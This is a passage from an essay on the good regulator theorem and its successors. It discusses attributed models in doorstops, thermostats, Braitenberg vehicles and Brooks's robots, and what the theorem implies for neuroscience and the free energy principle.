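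The theorem doesn't require the detective to investigate, though. A detective who stays undecided forever is a good regulator, because she never suspects the wrong person. One who blames the butler in every case is also a good regulator, because the regulating set may contain only the cases in which the butler is guilty. Both detectives' beliefs are as fixed as the doorstop's. Investigation becomes necessary only if the detective must also name the culprit correctly by a deadline, whoever is guilty. With these added requirements, her final state must differ according to the culprit, so information about the culprit has to reach her.

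### Braitenberg's vehicles and Brooks's robots

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary carts with light sensors wired directly to their motors. If brighter light on each sensor makes the wheel on the opposite side turn faster, the cart turns towards a lamp and looks as if it were pursuing it, although nothing in the wiring resembles a map of the room.

A simplified vehicle turns on the spot and has to keep a lamp within 90 degrees of straight ahead. Its only internal state is which sensor was brighter at the last reading, and it turns 10 degrees to that side. "Left" stands for the belief that the lamp is between straight ahead and 90 degrees to the left, and "right" for the same range on the right. Unlike the doorstop's beliefs, these change with the readings, but the vehicle keeps nothing from before the last reading. Virgo and colleagues expect many systems in artificial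 life to lie between the doorstop and the detective, relying partly on their own state and partly on how their surroundings and bodies behave.

Brooks based his case for intelligence without representation on real robots. He built them in layers, such as one for avoiding obstacles and another for wandering, each connecting sensors to motors without consulting a central model. If such a robot stays out of trouble indefinitely, Virgo and colleagues' theorem allows an observer to attribute beliefs about the room to it. But Brooks was arguing about what engineers have to build. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem obliged a designer to start with a model, and Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion from theirs. Brooks can therefore accept the new theorem without changing his robots, and they are no longer counterexamples to the claim that every good regulator has a model.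 However, "has a model" then no longer distinguishes his designs from the ones he opposed.

### A theorem that is true of doorstops

One can object that a statement which holds for doorstops can't tell us anything about minds. A related result by McGregor and colleagues strengthens this objection. They prove that, for agents whose goal is to bring about some event at least once, every deterministic pattern of behaviour is the single best policy for some combination of goal and believed environment. It is enough to suppose that the system believes any departure from its actual behaviour would remove its only remaining chance of success. For example, lying still is the best policy for a stone if we attribute to it a goal and the belief that moving would make that goal unreachable. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means that optimal behaviour for some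 goal can't serve as a test for agency. Richens and colleagues avoid this difficulty when they recover a model from an agent's choices, because they fix the goals in advance.

An observer can also infer an implausible belief from successful behaviour. In another example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent needs to succeed at least once. After its first step it has either succeeded and entered environment X, with a probability of 0.9, or failed and entered environment Y. It can't tell which. To succeed on the next step, it must take action A in X or action B in Y. The best policy is always to take B, because in X the agent has already succeeded. An observer can therefore describe the agent as certain that it is in Y, even though the probability of Y is only 0.1.

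Virgo and colleagues reply that any theorem of the form "every good regulator has a model" has to account for doorstops, and that theirs does so by allowing trivial models. They think the important property is how closely an agent is intertwined with its environment, but they don't define this and say that much remains to be worked out. Baltieri and colleagues define "trivial model" in a different sense, as a model that changes independently of everything else in the system it models. For example, a wristwatch is a trivial model of the system made up of the watch and the weather, because one can learn nothing about the weather from it.

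An attributed model can be trivial even if its beliefs change. Suppose a timer with no sensor replaces the thermostat and switches the heater on and off at alternate steps. The pairs (on, 1) and (off, 2) still form a regulating set, so the timer has the same two beliefs as the thermostat. The difference between the devices appears only under the largest regulating set in the table, which also works for both. If the heater is off and the room cools to 2, the thermostat leaves the heater off and its belief is "2 or 3", but if the room cools to 1, it switches the heater on and its belief becomes "1, 2 or 3". The timer switches the heater on in both cases. A useful measure of non-triviality would probably have to account for how much observations change the beliefs, and the result would still depend on which regulating set the observer had picked.

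Virgo and colleagues suggest some ways of removing the observer. One could study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set at once, or rank them by some number. One could also treat self-maintenance as the basic goal of living things, as some biologists do, and let the good set contain all the states in which the organism still exists. Ruffini's shared information is a possible ranking, and it rightly ranks a doorstop low, because a doorstop's program is too short to share much information with any other program. But an observer still has to decide which program is the regulator and which is the world.

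The reply succeeds in defending the theorem, but it concedes the point about minds, because the theorem itself does not distinguish the detective from the doorstop. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects similarly to using the 1970 theorem to argue that machines could be conscious. It argues that a thermostat has a model of the room's temperature in the relevant sense, yet nobody concludes that thermostats are conscious. That is a fair answer, but the paper also "grants entirely" that regulation requires an internal model, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved.

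### The theorem in brain science

The new theorem implies that any brain that keeps its owner alive has a model of its surroundings. Even if the good set is purely internal, such as a range of blood temperatures, the attributed beliefs are about the world outside. Virgo and colleagues see a possible connection here with enactivism, a school of cognitive science that traces meaning to an organism's need to maintain itself. But the theorem doesn't supply the "theoretical neurology" that Conant and Ashby promised, because a tortoise's shell has a model on the same terms, and an experimenter who learns that the brain has one still doesn't know what to look for.

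In *Being a beast machine*, Seth and Tsakiris (2018) argue that the sense of self arises from how the brain regulates the body. Interoception, the perception of the body from within, is central to their account, and they argue that it serves control. They also distinguish between having a model and being one. In Virgo and colleagues' usage, a system has a model if its states encode beliefs about something, while Conant and Ashby's regulator would at most be a model, because its actions mirror the states of the system it regulates. Virgo and colleagues say their own theorem is about having a model, but concede that "being" may fit it better, since the beliefs belong partly to the observer.

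The distinction matters because neuroscientists usually want to make the stronger claim. In *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2021) write that the brain anticipates the body's needs and tries to meet them before they arise, and that this requires a model of changing conditions inside the body. The brain may well work this way, but neither theorem establishes that it does. A direct connection from skin to muscle, with no prediction, could let Conant and Ashby's cow warm itself before its blood cools. To show that an animal predicts, an experimenter would have to find, for example, that it has learned to expect a cold draught and prepares before anything cold touches it, and then trace the signals responsible.

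The free energy principle, due to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is the most ambitious descendant of these ideas. Free energy here is a quantity from statistics, which one can write in bits as

free energy = −log₂ p(x) + the divergence of the agent's belief from the true posterior.

The first term on the right side measures how surprising the observation x is under the agent's model, and the divergence is zero only if the belief equals the posterior. In the earlier example of the noisy telegraph line, a received 1 has a probability of 0.5, so its surprise is 1 bit. A recipient who believes with probability 0.99 that the sender chose a 1 has a free energy of 1 bit, while one who still thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely has about 3.33 bits. An agent can reduce free energy by improving its beliefs or by acting to make its observations less surprising. According to the principle, any system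 that keeps itself intact can be described as doing both.

Friston's argument broadly resembles the new theorem. Some versions of it contain a "synchronisation map" from a system's internal states to beliefs about its surroundings, much like a belief map, and Virgo and colleagues began partly by trying to remove the approximations from one of these versions. They don't know whether the two results are precisely connected. According to McGregor and colleagues, researchers working on the free energy principle tend to look for one privileged set of beliefs about the environment a system actually inhabits, whereas those following the as-if programme accept every consistent set, including wildly mistaken ones.

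Its supporters also differ from Conant and Ashby about what a model is for. *A tale of two densities* distinguishes an organism's generative model from the process in the world that produces its sensations, and argues that the model works as a control system that selects actions. In *Inference to the Best Prediction*, Anil Seth similarly judges predictions by whether they help keep the body stable under many kinds of disturbance. Such a model can be inaccurate wherever accuracy does not affect survival.

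In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes objects that the principle is an unfalsifiable tautology, and notes that its proponents agree. He doesn't object in this way to the narrower hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus work by prediction, which could be false. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* answers that the principle is a mathematical structure for building theories, like Noether's theorem in physics, which links symmetries to conserved quantities. The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, since a theorem doesn't need to be falsifiable. But a physicist who uses Noether's theorem still has to find out which symmetries a system has, and a neuroscientist who starts from the free energy principle, or from either good regulator theorem, likewise has to find out which beliefs, if any, the brain's cells encode.
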